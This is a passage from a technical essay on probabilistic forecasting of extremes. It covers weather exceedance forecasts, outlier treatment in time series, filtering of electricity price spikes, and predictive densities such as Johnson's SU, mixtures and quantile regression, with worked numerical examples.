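This expression is 0.046 at a base rate of 1% and 0.0069 at 0.1%, so making the event ten times rarer improves the distributional method's relative performance nearly sevenfold. The constant multiplying the expression depends on the models and the amount of noise, so the formula does not give the size of the advantage at any particular base rate.

Baggio and Muzy then checked the result by simulation. They generated μ from twelve random inputs through a weighted sum of sines and cosines, and added noise at η² = 1 or η² = 10. They trained two small neural networks with the same hidden layers on 65,536 examples, one to classify exceedances and the other to predict Y itself. They repeated the training on 30 fresh samples for base rates between 0.1% and 30%. At 0.1%, the classifier had only about 65 exceedances to learn from. The errors followed the predicted curves closely, but the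 researchers fitted one constant for each curve, so the simulation tested the curves' shape and not their height.

Both methods had smaller errors at η² = 10 than at η² = 1, but lower skill measured against the base rate. In a noisy system, the true probability stays near the base rate and is easy to guess, so a small error in an estimated probability is not evidence that the event was foreseeable.

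The theory assumes that the outcome is Gaussian, the information shifts only its mean, the noise variance is constant and known, the distributional model has the correct form, and there are enough data for large-sample approximations to hold, which for the classifier means many exceedances. The distributional model should perform better under these strong assumptions, so the tests on real weather matter more.

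Baggio and Muzy forecast hourly wind speed and rainfall one to six hours ahead in southeastern France, using data from 2016 to 2018 at 278 weather stations for wind and 268 for rain. The inputs were recent measurements from each station and its ten nearest neighbours, and forecasts from two weather models run by Météo-France, the national weather service. The classifier and the distributional model used the same neural network apart from its output. The classifier had to be trained separately for each threshold, while one distributional model covered them all. For wind, the distributional model used the M-Rice distribution, a three-parameter family designed for turbulent wind. For rain, it combined a probability of no rain with a lognormal distribution for the amount.

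The table gives results for the rarest events reported in detail. The logarithmic score is the average negative logarithm of the probability assigned to the actual outcome, so lower is better.

| Forecast | Base rate | AUC, classifier | AUC, whole distribution | Logarithmic score, classifier | Logarithmic score, whole distribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wind, 1 hour | 0.5% | 0.963 | 0.982 | 0.019 | 0.010 |
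| Wind, 6 hours | 0.5% | 0.955 | 0.969 | 0.024 | 0.014 |
| Rain, 1 hour | about 0.4% | 0.954 | 0.972 | 0.025 | 0.018 |
| Rain, 6 hours | about 0.4% | 0.872 | 0.941 | 0.031 | 0.019 |

Always forecasting the base rate of 0.4% would score about 0.026, which is better than the rain classifier scored at six hours. The two methods' scores were much closer for events ten times more common. For rain at a base rate of 4%, for example, the six-hour scores were 0.104 for the classifier and 0.093 for the distributional method. The distributional method did better on every measure, and its lead grew as the events became rarer, as the theory predicts.

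Baggio and Muzy also used the Peirce skill score, which is the hit rate (the share of events that had a warning) minus the false-alarm rate (the share of non-events that had one). For wind, the distributional method's score rose with the threshold, as in the Gaussian model. For rain, it stayed at about 0.85 one hour ahead and 0.75 six hours ahead, however extreme the rain. Baggio and Muzy suggest that the inputs distinguish wet hours from dry ones better than they distinguish heavy rain from moderate rain.

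They conclude that a substantial part of the forecastable signal in these extremes comes from predictable shifts of the whole distribution. Part of the evidence is that the choice of distribution made little difference. For rain, an inverse Gaussian did about as well as the lognormal, and a Weibull did only slightly worse. The first version of the paper, *Forecasting threshold exceedance of atmospheric variables at a specific location*, went further, suggesting that such shifts, and not "unpredictable, fat-tailed anomalies", primarily drive extreme exceedances. The softer wording seems right, because using all the data would help even if shifts explained only part of the signal. The thresholds also stop at a base rate of about 0.2%, where there are still thousands of exceedances to learn from, so the tests provide little evidence about record-breaking events.

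The test data were not fully separate from the training data either. Baggio and Muzy split the record by randomly chosen dates, so a two-day storm could appear in both sets, and they scored the models partly on data they had used to decide when to stop training. Both methods had the same advantage, so the comparison between them is more trustworthy than the absolute scores.

A shift of the whole distribution on one scale may not look like a shift on the scale that matters to the user. In the kinked-curve example, a simple shift in volume changed the skewness of the price. It may help to find a scale, such as volume, on which the predictable part is a shift, and to model the event there.

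### Predicting when a forecast will fail

A forecaster can apply the same reasoning to a forecast's errors. A five-day temperature forecast that is wrong by 8 degrees is a rare event, and there may be signs beforehand that the forecast is unreliable.

Hallerberg, Bröcker and colleagues (2011), in *Predicting Failures of Point Forecasts*, tested this on 1,814 forecasts of noon temperature at London's Heathrow airport between 2001 and 2005. ECMWF's main high-resolution model made the forecasts five days ahead, with an average error of 2 degrees and a largest error of 12.35. ECMWF also ran a 51-member ensemble at lower resolution. To predict an error of at least 5 degrees, for instance, Hallerberg and colleagues issued a warning when a large enough share of the ensemble members differed from the main forecast by at least 5 degrees.

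This simple count worked about as well as a second method that estimated the probability of a large error from past cases, and better for errors above 5 degrees, where there were too few cases to estimate the probability well. Larger errors were also easier to predict than smaller ones by every measure used, at least up to 3 to 6 degrees, beyond which there were too few events to be sure. The ensemble only had to show that the atmosphere was in a state where small differences grow quickly, not which way the forecast would be wrong. How often outcomes fall outside the ensemble is a separate question.

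Meteorologists call the worst failures of large-scale forecasts "busts". One common definition is a six-day forecast whose pattern of departures from normal in pressure-related heights in the middle atmosphere has a correlation of less than 40% with the observed pattern. *Track-Dependent Links between Tropical Cyclones and Extratropical Predictability* (2026) cites work by Lillo and Parsons, who found that busts over Europe peak in September and October, when Atlantic hurricanes are most active. A forecaster can therefore use the calendar and a hurricane map to widen the predictive distribution before looking at any ensemble.

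A second model can help to show whether a bust was avoidable. *Hybrid weather prediction using spectral nudging toward machine-learning forecasts* (2026) compares ECMWF's physical model with a hybrid that steers the physical model towards machine-learning forecasts. From June 2024 to February 2026, the hybrid had substantially fewer busts over Europe, North America and East Asia. It had about as many as ECMWF's purely machine-learned model, but the two did not always fail on the same dates. When one model fails and another succeeds with much the same starting information, that information may well have been enough to avoid the bust, although, as with Hurricane Melissa, the success could be luck.

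### Early-warning indicators and false alarms

For some systems, researchers know the equations well enough to look for a single precursor, which Farazmand and Sapsis (2018), in *Extreme Events*, call an indicator. They pair its current value with the largest value the variable of interest reaches during a set future window. From many such pairs, they estimate the probability of an upcoming extreme for each value of the indicator. This is the conditional probability again, with the information set reduced to one number.

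Farazmand and Sapsis forecast extreme bursts in the rate at which a simulated turbulent flow loses energy. Their indicator was the strength of one large-scale wave component, which drops shortly before a burst. The probability of a burst was close to 0 when this strength was above 0.5 and close to 1 when it was below 0.3. These forecasts were for a window starting one time unit ahead. When the window started more than four units ahead, the indicator had no predictive power. The forecast was therefore near the pure-signal limit at short range and at the pure-noise limit only slightly further out.

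Ocean rogue waves were harder to predict. Farazmand and Sapsis's indicator measures how closely the present waves resemble groups of a dangerous size and length. Even when it was low, the probability of a rogue wave was between 5% and 20%. Missed events made up 5.9% of all predictions, which they describe as relatively few, but when an event is rare, misses can be a small share of all predictions and still be a large share of the events.

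When an event is rare, a forecast can also have a high Peirce score even though most of its warnings are false alarms. The rain forecasts in France scored about 0.85, which is what a hit rate of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 5% would give. With a base rate of 0.4%, only about one warning in 15 would then be followed by the event. Katsidoniotaki and Sapsis therefore judge precursors by both precision, the share of warnings that prove right, and recall, or hit rate. Lowering the alarm threshold improves recall but usually lowers precision.

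Consonni and Magri (2026), in *Precursors of extreme events and critical transitions*, report 100% precision and recall for two precursors in systems that combine fast and slow motion. Before a burst, small disturbances grow in directions that line up, and the precursors track this alignment. The authors tested the precursors on simulated systems, where a researcher can calculate these directions exactly. Instruments in the open sea or on a power grid measure only part of the system, and with some error.

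The same issues arise for tipping points, which are abrupt and often irreversible changes such as the collapse of an ocean current. The most common warning sign is that a system recovers more slowly from small disturbances as it nears tipping. Du Plessis, Volodina and colleagues (2026) set out the mathematics in *From trends to optimized forecasts*: if a variable returns to normal at a rate α, the correlation between measurements taken a time Δ apart is e^(−αΔ). With monthly measurements, the correlation is 0.37 when α is 1 per month and 0.90 when α is 0.1 per month. For the most typical kind of tipping point, α² falls linearly to zero if the outside pressure on the system grows steadily, so a forecaster can extend the line to estimate when the system will tip.

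The straight line can mislead if the outside pressure reverses, a different part of the system becomes the unstable one, or the system is still too far from tipping for the formula to hold. A large random shock can also tip a system that shows no sign of slowing. Du Plessis and colleagues argue that a warning needs a deadline, since nobody can check a prediction that a system will tip at some unspecified time. With a deadline, forecasters can count hits and false alarms and choose an alarm threshold that reflects how harmful each kind of mistake is. If acting has no downside, the sensible choice is to act without waiting for a warning.

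## Sorting past extremes before fitting a model

Forecasters often remove or alter some past extremes before fitting a model, which leaves fewer extremes in the training data. They have to decide whether each unusual value is a recording error, a shock that will not recur, or a tail event that the model must be able to reproduce. This step can take only a few lines of code, yet it may affect the forecast probability of an extreme more than the choice of model does.

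Statisticians who work on this problem call any value that fits a model badly an outlier, whether or not anyone could have foreseen it. A predictable extreme therefore counts as an outlier when the model lacks the input that explains it.

Calling a value a "spike" doesn't settle how to sort it either, because definitions differ. *Evaluating Time Series Foundation Models for Electricity Price Forecasting* (2026) counts every price below the 5th or above the 95th percentile as a spike, so one price in ten is a spike even in a calm year. *Large Language Models for Forecasting of Electricity Price Spikes* (2026) uses a fixed threshold of 600 Australian dollars per MWh for Australian prices. It also excludes forecasts issued within an hour of any period when an administered price cap or floor applied or the market was suspended. Those prices are genuine, but administrators set them, so they reveal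 little about how supply and demand produce a spike.

### Additive and innovational outliers

In 1972, Fox distinguished two types of outliers in time series, as Boug, Hungnes and Kurita recount in *Getting Back on Track* (2024). An additive outlier changes one observation without affecting the underlying process. An innovational outlier is a shock to the process itself, so it also affects later values.

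The simplest model in which shocks carry over is the first-order autoregression, or AR(1):

Y_t = m + φ(Y_{t−1} − m) + ε_t.

Here m is the long-run mean, φ is the share of each departure from the mean that persists into the next period, and ε_t is a new random shock. Suppose something of size ω happens at time T, and let I_t equal 1 at time T and 0 otherwise. If Z is the series that the forecaster observes, the two kinds of outlier are:

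- additive: Z_t = Y_t + ωI_t
- innovational: Z_t = m + φ(Z_{t−1} − m) + ε_t + ωI_t

Chen and Liu (1993), in *Joint Estimation of Model Parameters and Outlier Effects in Time Series*, define both for a wider family of models and add the level shift, a permanent step, and the temporary change, which fades at a rate the analyst chooses.

Suppose an hourly price has a mean of 50 euros, φ = 0.6 and shocks with a standard deviation of 10 euros. If the price jumps from 50 to 150 euros, the forecasts for the next few hours depend on the type of outlier.

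| Hours ahead | Forecast if additive | Forecast if innovational |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 110 |
| 2 | 50 | 86 |
| 3 | 50 | 71.6 |
| 4 | 50 | 63.0 |

A forecaster who mistakes an additive outlier for an innovational one will be 60 euros too high on average in the first hour. The forecaster cannot tell the types apart from the data at that point, because Chen and Liu show that for the last observation in a series, the estimated effect is the same under all four types. A probabilistic forecast can allow for both possibilities. If half of past spikes vanished within the hour, it can put half its probability around 50 euros and half around 110. A single forecast of 80 euros would give a price that is unlikely under either type.

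The next observation usually settles the question, but it can create a false extreme. If the price returns to 50 after an additive outlier, a model that does not correct for the outlier will have forecast 110 and will record an error of −60. Burman and Otto (1988), in *Outliers in Time Series*, call an error like this, next to an outlier and opposite in sign, a shadow. A method that builds its predictive distribution from past errors, as the X-Model does with volumes, would then count this error as a genuine large fall.

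Norwegian household consumption fell by almost 20% in the first half of 2020. Boug and colleagues forecast it up to mid-2024, treating the nine pandemic quarters as additive outliers, as innovational outliers, or as ordinary data. When the data ended with the first normal quarter after the pandemic, the root mean squared errors were about 5% for the additive treatment, 10% for the innovational one and 8% without correction. When the data ended one quarter earlier, the additive treatment was barely better than no correction (5.5% against 5.7%). The additive treatment suited this series because consumption recovered quickly, which Boug and colleagues already knew when they made the comparison. They suggest that innovational outliers may suit financial crises or wars better, because recovery can take much longer.

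### What each treatment does to the tail

Suppose a forecaster has 1,000 past hourly prices, ten of them above 500 euros. Eight of those ten came in the 40 hours when the wind forecast was very low. From this record, the forecaster would estimate a 20% chance of a price above 500 euros in an hour with such a forecast and about 0.2% in any other hour. The table shows how the usual treatments change this evidence.

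| Treatment | What the forecaster does | What the fitted model implies for prices above 500 |
|---|---|---|
| Delete | Drops the ten prices or replaces them with ordinary ones | Almost impossible, whatever the wind |
| Cap | Sets the ten prices to 500 | Prices reach 500 about as often as they should, but hardly ever pass it |
| Robust estimation | Gives extreme values little weight in the fit | Depends on the assumed shape, and almost impossible if it is normal |
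| Dummy variables | Adds an input for each of the ten hours that absorbs its shock | Almost impossible, because every dummy is zero in the future |
| Keep | Fits a density that allows heavy tails, with wind as an input | About 1% overall and up to 20% when the wind is low |

Deleting the prices makes the model miss an extreme it could have predicted. A dummy variable has much the same effect on the fit. In Boug and colleagues' model, the innovational correction uses one dummy per pandemic quarter and gives the same parameter estimates as leaving out the whole pandemic.

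Robust estimation keeps outliers from distorting the centre of a fitted distribution, but it does not model the tail. Cornell, Dinh and Pourmousavi (2023), in *A probabilistic forecast methodology for volatile electricity prices*, report that South Australian prices in 2021 had a mean of 51 Australian dollars and a standard deviation of 334. Half of all prices lay within 30 dollars of the median, which would imply a standard deviation of only 44 if prices were normally distributed. A normal density with a standard deviation of 44 makes a price above 600 practically impossible. Raising the standard deviation to 334 gives such a price a probability of 5%, but also gives a price below −300 a probability of about 15%, even though most prices cluster around 39. Cleaning the data would not make a normal density fit these prices.

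Cleaning can also remove too much. Chen and Liu's procedure fits a model, tests every time point for each type of outlier, and flags effects larger than a chosen number of standard errors. It then adjusts the series, refits, and repeats until it finds no new outliers. They tested it on simulated AR(1) series of 100 values with φ = 0.6, normal shocks with a standard deviation of 1, and one additive outlier of size 5. The last column below gives the probability of a shock above 3 under a normal distribution with the estimated standard deviation.

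| Cut-off for flagging | Average estimate of φ | Average estimate of the standard deviation | Implied probability of a shock above 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No cleaning | 0.49 | 1.29 | 1.0% |
| 3.0 standard errors | 0.59 | 0.93 | 0.06% |
| 2.25 standard errors | 0.64 | 0.72 | 0.002% |
| True values | 0.60 | 1.00 | 0.135% |

With no cleaning, one bad value makes the estimated tail probability about seven times too high. The strict cut-off of 2.25 wrongly flags about four ordinary values per series and makes the estimate nearly 80 times too low. The middle row is the most accurate, but its estimate is still less than half the true probability. Part of that shortfall comes from the short series, because the estimated standard deviation was only 0.95 even when Chen and Liu gave the model the outlier's exact position.

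All of this assumed normal shocks, for which a value of 5 almost certainly comes from outside the process. Chen and Liu tried skewed shocks from an exponential distribution. The procedure still found the extreme values, but it could not tell outliers from ordinary draws. Electricity prices, rainfall and insurance claims have skewed or heavy-tailed distributions, so a statistical test alone cannot tell which of their extremes are outliers.

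### Filtering spikes from Australian prices

Cornell and colleagues measured how filtering affects each part of a predictive distribution. They made day-ahead forecasts of five-minute prices in South Australia from 2018 to 2021 and described the distribution by nine quantiles between 2.5% and 97.5%. The outcome should fall below the quantile at level q with probability q.

They scored each quantile with the pinball loss. If the forecast quantile is x and the outcome is y, the loss is

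q(y − x) if y ≥ x, and (1 − q)(x − y) if y < x.

Like the CRPS, the pinball loss is a proper score. For a 97.5% quantile forecast of 300 dollars, a price of 50 dollars adds 0.025 × 250 = 6.25 to the loss, while a price of 15,100 dollars, the market's ceiling in 2021, adds 0.975 × 14,800 = 14,430. One spike to the ceiling adds as much loss as eight days of five-minute prices at 50 dollars.

The spike has much less influence on the best forecast. Raising x by one dollar lowers the loss by 0.975 for every price above x and raises it by 0.025 for every price below, so the best x has 39 prices below it for every one above, no matter how far above x those prices are. Capping a spike at any level above x therefore leaves the best constant forecast unchanged, but replacing the spike with an ordinary price lowers that forecast.

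Cornell and colleagues replaced price spikes with the most recent ordinary price. They classed a positive price as a spike if it exceeded the sum of the 97.5% quantiles of the past year's and past month's prices. A negative price was a spike if it fell below the average of the two corresponding 2.5% quantiles. They trained each model once on the raw prices and once on the filtered ones. The models were a linear quantile regression, three versions of a quantile regression forest (which averages many decision trees) and a support vector machine that forecasts a single value.

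Filtering improved the pinball loss at most quantiles, with substantial gains for most models between the 10% and 95% levels. One likely reason is that the models use prices from one day and one week earlier as inputs. Quantile regression is robust to extreme outcomes but not to extreme inputs, and a spike at 15,000 dollars becomes an extreme input on two later days.

At the lowest quantiles, the models trained on raw prices did better. Cornell and colleagues explain that negative spikes had become frequent enough in the later years to fall within the range the forecasts were supposed to cover. The filter's rule probably added to the filtered models' disadvantage. In a steady market where both low quantiles are −100, it replaces every price below −100, which is about 2.5% of all prices. The 2.5% quantile of the filtered series then lies near the 5% quantile of the raw one, and actual prices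 will fall below the forecast about twice as often as they should. On the high side, if both high quantiles are 300, the filter leaves every price up to 600 unchanged.

For forecasters who need a wider range of quantiles, Cornell and colleagues suggest training the inner quantiles on the filtered series and the extreme ones on the raw series. For consistency, they used the filtered prices throughout the rest of their own study. The split seems sensible, although quantiles trained on different data can cross and would then need reordering. For example, the 2.5% quantile could end up above the 5% one. Their final model's 95% intervals contained only 90.8% of prices. Filtering may have contributed to this shortfall, but it cannot be the whole explanation, because the 50% intervals were also too narrow and contained only 47% of prices.

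### Stable estimates against evidence on the tail

The usual argument for cleaning is that a few extreme values make a model's estimates unstable. Burman and Otto tested whether cleaning improves forecasts, using 60 monthly series from the US Census Bureau, such as retail sales and housing starts. They found outliers in 45 of the series. Adjusting those outliers lowered the average forecast error or left it unchanged in 30 series, and raised it by more than 1% in only eight. However, Burman and Otto also adjusted the outcomes for outliers before comparing them with the forecasts, reasoning that no forecast can be expected to anticipate an outlier. Their test therefore shows that cleaning often helps with ordinary months, but it could not have detected any harm to forecasts of extremes.

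The benefit of sorting also depends on the type of forecast. Ledolter (1989), in *The effect of additive outliers on the forecasts from ARIMA models*, found that an additive outlier hardly affects single-value forecasts unless it occurs close to the time of the forecast. But it inflates the estimated variance, so prediction intervals are quite sensitive to it. Probabilistic forecasters therefore have more reason than others to remove false extremes and keep real ones.

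Some methods reduce the influence of extremes without discarding them. *Isotonic Quantile Regression Averaging for uncertainty quantification of electricity price forecasts* (2025) transforms prices to a scale on which spikes are smaller, forecasts on that scale, and transforms the results back. The inverse hyperbolic sine, a common choice, turns a price 300 units above the median into 6.4. The spike keeps its rank, but transforming back magnifies forecast errors. If the true price is 300 above the median, a forecast that is 0.5 too high on the transformed scale becomes about 495 above it.

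Another option is to keep the extremes and fit a density that can accommodate them. Leão and Lobo (2023), in *A Bayesian Skew-heavy-tailed modelling for loss reserving*, simulated insurance claims that included extreme outliers and estimated the reserve, the money needed for claims not yet paid. The true reserve was 33,047. A normal model for the logarithm of the claims gave a median of 47,993, and a model with skewness and heavy tails gave 34,340. The chain ladder, a standard method that projects past payment patterns forward, gave 22,835. These results show how badly a normal model can handle extremes that belong in the data. They are weak evidence of how much real insurers would gain, because they come from a single dataset simulated from the same skewed, heavy-tailed distribution that the most accurate model assumed.

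The arguments for cleaning out past extremes and for keeping them mostly concern different parts of the distribution. Ordinary values provide plenty of evidence about the centre, so giving extremes less weight there loses little information. The tail may have only ten relevant values, and deleting them makes the forecast there depend on whatever shape the forecaster assumed.

### A rule for deciding

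A workable rule is to ask whether the same kind of event could happen again, and then whether the data include its drivers in a form available before the forecast.

After dealing with recording errors, the forecaster should use a dummy variable for a real event that cannot recur, or a level shift if the event's effect was permanent. Burman and Otto's data include a massive drop in sales at US variety stores in 1976, when the W. T. Grant chain closed. That closure could not recur and lowered sales in every later month, so it needs a level shift.

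If an extreme event could recur and its drivers are recorded, it should stay in the data and the drivers should become model inputs. German electricity rose above 800 euros per MWh in November 2024, which *Analyzing Uncertainty Quantification in Statistical and Deep Learning Models for Probabilistic Electricity Price Forecasting* (2025) attributes to low wind, little sunshine and insufficient fossil generation. Forecasts of wind and solar output are public, so a model trained on data that includes this price can learn when similar prices are likely.

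The causes of predictable extremes may be less obvious than the weather. Burman and Otto found dips in US shipments of farm machinery in October 1970, 1973 and 1976, when the manufacturer International Harvester was renegotiating its three-year labour contract. A forecaster who had deleted the first two dips as one-off disruptions would have missed the third, even though the timing of the renegotiation was known in advance.

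An event that could recur but that nothing on record explains, such as a sudden power station failure, should still stay in the data. It can then add equally to the tail of every day's forecast, while a robust method keeps it from shifting the centre.

The first question is whether the same kind of event could happen again, since no event recurs exactly. Treating the pandemic quarters as additive outliers worked well for forecasting Norwegian consumption over the following two years. But a bank that wants to know the risk of another 20% fall needs a model that takes the last one into account. One episode in the 155 quarters from 1983 to early 2022 suggests a roughly 0.6% chance per quarter of another beginning. This estimate is very rough, but it is better than the near-zero probability that the cleaned data imply.

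When a value is doubtful, the forecaster can fit the model with and without it and compare the tail probabilities. If they differ greatly, as they can when a temperature record includes the 2021 heatwave, anyone using the forecast should know how much it depends on that one value.

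## Choosing a predictive density whose shape changes with the forecast level

After sorting the past extremes, the forecaster has to choose the kind of density to fit to them. The simplest kind is a constant-shape density, which takes one distribution of errors and moves it to wherever the forecast is, sometimes stretching it on the way. In symbols, Y = m + sZ, where m is the forecast level, s is the spread, and Z has the same distribution on every occasion. It follows that

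P(Y < m − ks) = P(Z < −k).

The right-hand side contains neither m nor s, so a fall of three standard deviations has the same probability at every forecast level.

In the kinked-curve example from the German market, the true probability that the price ends more than three standard deviations below its mean depends heavily on the forecast level. It is about 0.13% when the forecast volume is 3 GW above the kink and 2.4% when it is half a GW above. A density with a constant shape must give such a fall the same probability in both cases. If most of the past hours were far from the kink, that probability will be close to 0.13%, and a fall near the kink will look like an outlier even though it was foreseeable.

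Many common methods give the predictive density the same shape at every forecast level. These include any method that adds a random past error to today's forecast or puts a normal distribution with one fixed standard deviation around it. The alternatives below are roughly in order of flexibility, and the more flexible ones generally need more data.

### Letting the spread vary

A cheap improvement is to let the standard deviation change from one forecast to the next. Weather services have done this since 2005 with a formula that Gneiting and colleagues introduced, and which *Rigorous uncertainty quantification of probabilistic AI weather forecasts with conformal prediction* (2026) uses as a benchmark. If an ensemble has mean X̄ and variance S², the predictive density is normal with

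mean a + bX̄ and variance c + dS².

Suppose a = 0, b = 1, c = 1 and d = 1.5. When the ensemble members agree closely (S = 1 degree), the predictive standard deviation is 1.6 degrees, and a temperature 8 degrees above the forecast has a probability of about one in five million. When they disagree (S = 4), the standard deviation is 5 degrees and the probability is 5.5%. The formula has only four coefficients, so fitting it takes little data, and it may be enough for a variable such as temperature.

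The density is still only shifted and rescaled, though. As with the Australian prices, a normal density wide enough for a large move in one direction gives an equally large move in the other direction the same probability. Heavier tails do not fix this. *Probabilistic Forecasting for Day-ahead Electricity Prices, Battery Trading Strategies* (2026) models German prices with Student's t-distribution, with a scale that depends on fuel costs and residual load (demand minus wind and solar output). This density can widen on a risky day, but only equally in both directions.

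### Regression on location, scale and shape

Rigby and Stasinopoulos proposed a more general approach in 2005, called generalised additive models for location, scale and shape (GAMLSS). The forecaster picks a family of distributions and writes a separate regression for each of its parameters. For a family with four parameters and a set of inputs X, the simplest version is

μ = Xβ₁, log σ = Xβ₂, ν = Xβ₃, log τ = Xβ₄.

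Here μ sets the location, σ the scale, ν the skewness and τ the weight of the tails. The logarithms keep σ and τ positive. The inputs could be tomorrow's wind and load forecasts, and smooth curves can replace the straight lines.

Johnson's SU distribution, a distorted normal, is a popular family for electricity prices. We can draw a value from it by taking a standard normal number Z, calculating S = sinh((Z + ν)/τ), then shifting and stretching S until it has mean μ and standard deviation σ. The hyperbolic sine is nearly a straight line around zero and grows exponentially further out, so it magnifies large values of Z. A negative ν makes the left tail longer. As τ grows, the distortion disappears and the distribution becomes normal.

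With the mean and standard deviation held fixed, the shape parameters alone can change tail probabilities a great deal. A fall of more than three standard deviations has a probability of 0.13% under the normal distribution. With τ = 2, it is 0.45% at ν = 0 and 1.0% at ν = −1, while the probability of an equally large rise drops to 0.06%. A regression that moves ν from 0 to −1 as the wind forecast rises therefore more than doubles the probability of such a fall.

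### What varying the shape added in Spain

Ciarreta, Muniain and Zarraga (2026), in *A distributional modelling approach with application to electricity price forecasting*, tested how much the extra regressions help, using hourly Spanish day-ahead prices from 2020 to 2024. They fitted a separate model for each hour of the day to the previous 730 days, forecast the next day, and repeated this for each day in the last three years of the data. The inputs were forecasts of wind, solar output and load, recent prices, the calendar, and markers for events such as the pandemic lockdown and the war in Ukraine.

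They compared a normal density with three versions of Johnson's SU. Location and scale varied in all three. One version kept both shape parameters constant, one let only the skewness vary, and one let both vary. They also tried the sinh-arcsinh distribution, another four-parameter family, with constant shape. The table gives the average pinball loss, the quantile score that Cornell and colleagues used in Australia. The third column leaves out the third hour of the day.

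| Predictive density | Loss at the 1% quantile | Same, without hour 3 | Loss at the 99% quantile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 1.87 | 1.91 | 1.55 |
| Johnson's SU, constant shape | 3.53 | 1.19 | 1.38 |
| Johnson's SU, skewness varies | 1.20 | 1.22 | 1.63 |
| Johnson's SU, all four parameters vary | 1.13 | 1.14 | 1.29 |
| Sinh-arcsinh, constant shape | 1.24 | 1.26 | 1.42 |

Holding the shape constant raises the loss at the 1% quantile from 1.13 to 3.53, but the 3.53 has a standard error of 2.35, and nearly all of the increase comes from hour 3, where the loss was 57.16. The errors for that hour look like the result of a single bad forecast, with the whole predictive distribution some 64,000 euros too high on one night. That is sixteen times the market's upper price limit. The shift is about the same at every quantile, which suggests that the problem was the estimated location rather than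 the shape. Cutting forecasts off at the price limits would have removed most of the loss.

Without that hour, replacing the normal with a constant-shape Johnson's SU lowers the loss from 1.91 to 1.19, and varying the shape lowers it by about another 5%, to 1.14. In this market, most of the gain in the lower tail came from using a skewed, heavy-tailed family rather than from varying its shape. Even with all hours included, the difference between 3.53 and 1.13 is not statistically significant (p = 0.31).

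The evidence for varying the shape is stronger in the upper tail. At the 99% quantile, the version with four varying parameters had a lower loss than the constant-shape version (1.29 against 1.38, p = 0.01), and it beat the sinh-arcsinh density significantly in both tails. When only the skewness varied, the 99% loss was worse than the normal's, but one hour again accounts for much of it, and the errors in that hour are consistent with a single forecast about 7,000 euros too low. Regressions this complex can produce absurd values on rare days, so forecasters need a check that catches them before anyone trades on the forecast.

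The lowest Spanish price in the five years was −2 euros, so the 1% quantile mostly concerns prices close to zero. The comparison therefore provides little evidence about a collapse like the German one of April 2015.

### Neural networks that output the parameters

Linear regressions miss interactions unless the modeller includes them. For example, a forecast of strong wind may affect the lower tail only when demand is also low. A neural network can learn such interactions. Any network that forecasts a single value can be adapted to forecast a distribution by replacing its last layer with one that outputs the parameters of a density, and training it on a score for the whole density.

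Marcjasz, Narajewski and colleagues (2022), in *Distributional neural networks for electricity price forecasting*, used such a density for German day-ahead prices. Their network takes one set of inputs for the whole day and outputs the four parameters of a Johnson's SU distribution for each of the 24 hours. They retrained it every day on the most recent 1,456 days and tested it on 554 days ending in December 2020. Its CRPS was about 1.30, against 1.35 for the same kind of network with a normal output. Quantile regressions built on single-value forecasts had a CRPS between 1.40 and 1.66.

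The gain from the two extra shape parameters was 3 to 4%, smaller than the variation between training runs. Marcjasz and colleagues searched for the best network settings four times, and the CRPS of the resulting networks differed by up to 10%, although they had performed almost equally well on the data used to choose them. The average of the four forecasts was better than any one of them.

The way a forecaster combines densities from several networks affects the forecast of extremes. Suppose one network puts its 5% quantile at −70 euros and the other three put theirs at 20. Mixing the four densities in equal parts keeps a probability of at least 1.25% for prices below −70. Averaging the quantiles puts the combined 5% quantile at −2.5 euros, which almost removes the one network's warning of very low prices. Over the whole test, the two schemes had nearly the same CRPS (1.304 for mixing and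 1.299 for averaging quantiles), and averaging the quantiles gave prediction intervals with much better coverage. But these scores come mostly from ordinary hours, so they don't show which scheme is better when the networks disagree about a spike.

### Mixtures of regimes

Johnson's SU has a single hump. When prices either behave normally or collapse, a mixture of two densities may fit better, with a weight that changes from hour to hour. Suppose the normal regime is N(30, 8²), a normal density with mean 30 and standard deviation 8, and the spike regime is N(−40, 30²). If the spike regime has weight w, then

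P(price < −50) = (1 − w) Φ((−50 − 30)/8) + w Φ((−50 + 40)/30).

The first term is practically zero because −50 lies ten standard deviations below the normal regime's mean, and the second is 0.369w. The table compares the mixture with a single normal density that has the same mean and standard deviation.

| Weight of the spike regime | Median price | Mean price | Probability below −50, mixture | Probability below −50, matching normal |
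|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 30.0 | 29.9 | 0.04% | practically 0 |
| 1% | 29.9 | 29.3 | 0.4% | practically 0 |
| 5% | 29.5 | 26.5 | 1.8% | 0.002% |
| 20% | 27.5 | 16.0 | 7.4% | 1.9% |

A price of −55 is an unforeseeable outlier in the first row and a predictable extreme in the last. The median forecasts differ by only 2.5 euros, so both hours would look ordinary to anyone who saw only the median. In the last row, the matching normal distribution gives a price above 80 a probability of 2.2%, while the mixture gives it less than one in 100,000.

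The weight usually comes from a logistic regression, w = 1/(1 + e^(−(α + βx))), where x is an input known beforehand. If x is the forecast residual load in GW and β is −0.55, a drop of 10 GW raises the weight from 0.1% to 20%. In a mixture density network, a neural network sets the weights and the densities together from the inputs. *Beyond Point Forecasts* (2026) describes this version in its survey of probabilistic forecasting methods.

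Mixtures are demanding because the spike regime has to be learned from past spikes. With ten past collapses and a true standard deviation of 30 euros, the estimated centre has a standard error of about 9.5 euros. Moving the centre from −40 to −30 lowers the 7.4% to 5.0%, and moving it to −50 raises it to 10%. These errors are tolerable compared with the 200-fold change that the weight produces, so it makes sense to spend most of the effort on predicting the weight. If the recorded spikes were all shallow, though, a deep one will still come as a surprise. The two-regime benchmark for April 2015 had this fault. Its forecast shifted in the right direction but greatly underestimated the fall.

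Fitting can also fail if one regime centres on a single past price and its standard deviation shrinks towards zero. The likelihood, which measures how well the model explains the data, then grows without limit. Setting a minimum value for each standard deviation prevents this.

### Quantile regression

The forecaster can also avoid naming a family and model the quantiles directly. In its simplest form, quantile regression draws a straight line for each probability level α,

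Q(α) = a(α) + b(α) · m,

where m is a single-value forecast and the coefficients minimise the pinball loss at that level. If the slopes b(α) were all equal, the density would have a constant shape. When they differ, the shape changes with the level.

For example, let the median equal the forecast m, the 95% quantile equal m + 16, and the 5% quantile equal 1.4m − 40. At a forecast of 60 euros, the 5% quantile is 44 and the interval is symmetric. At 20 euros, the 5% quantile is −12, so the lower side of the interval is twice as wide as the upper side. Above 100 euros, the 5% quantile exceeds the median, so the forecaster has to reorder the quantiles.

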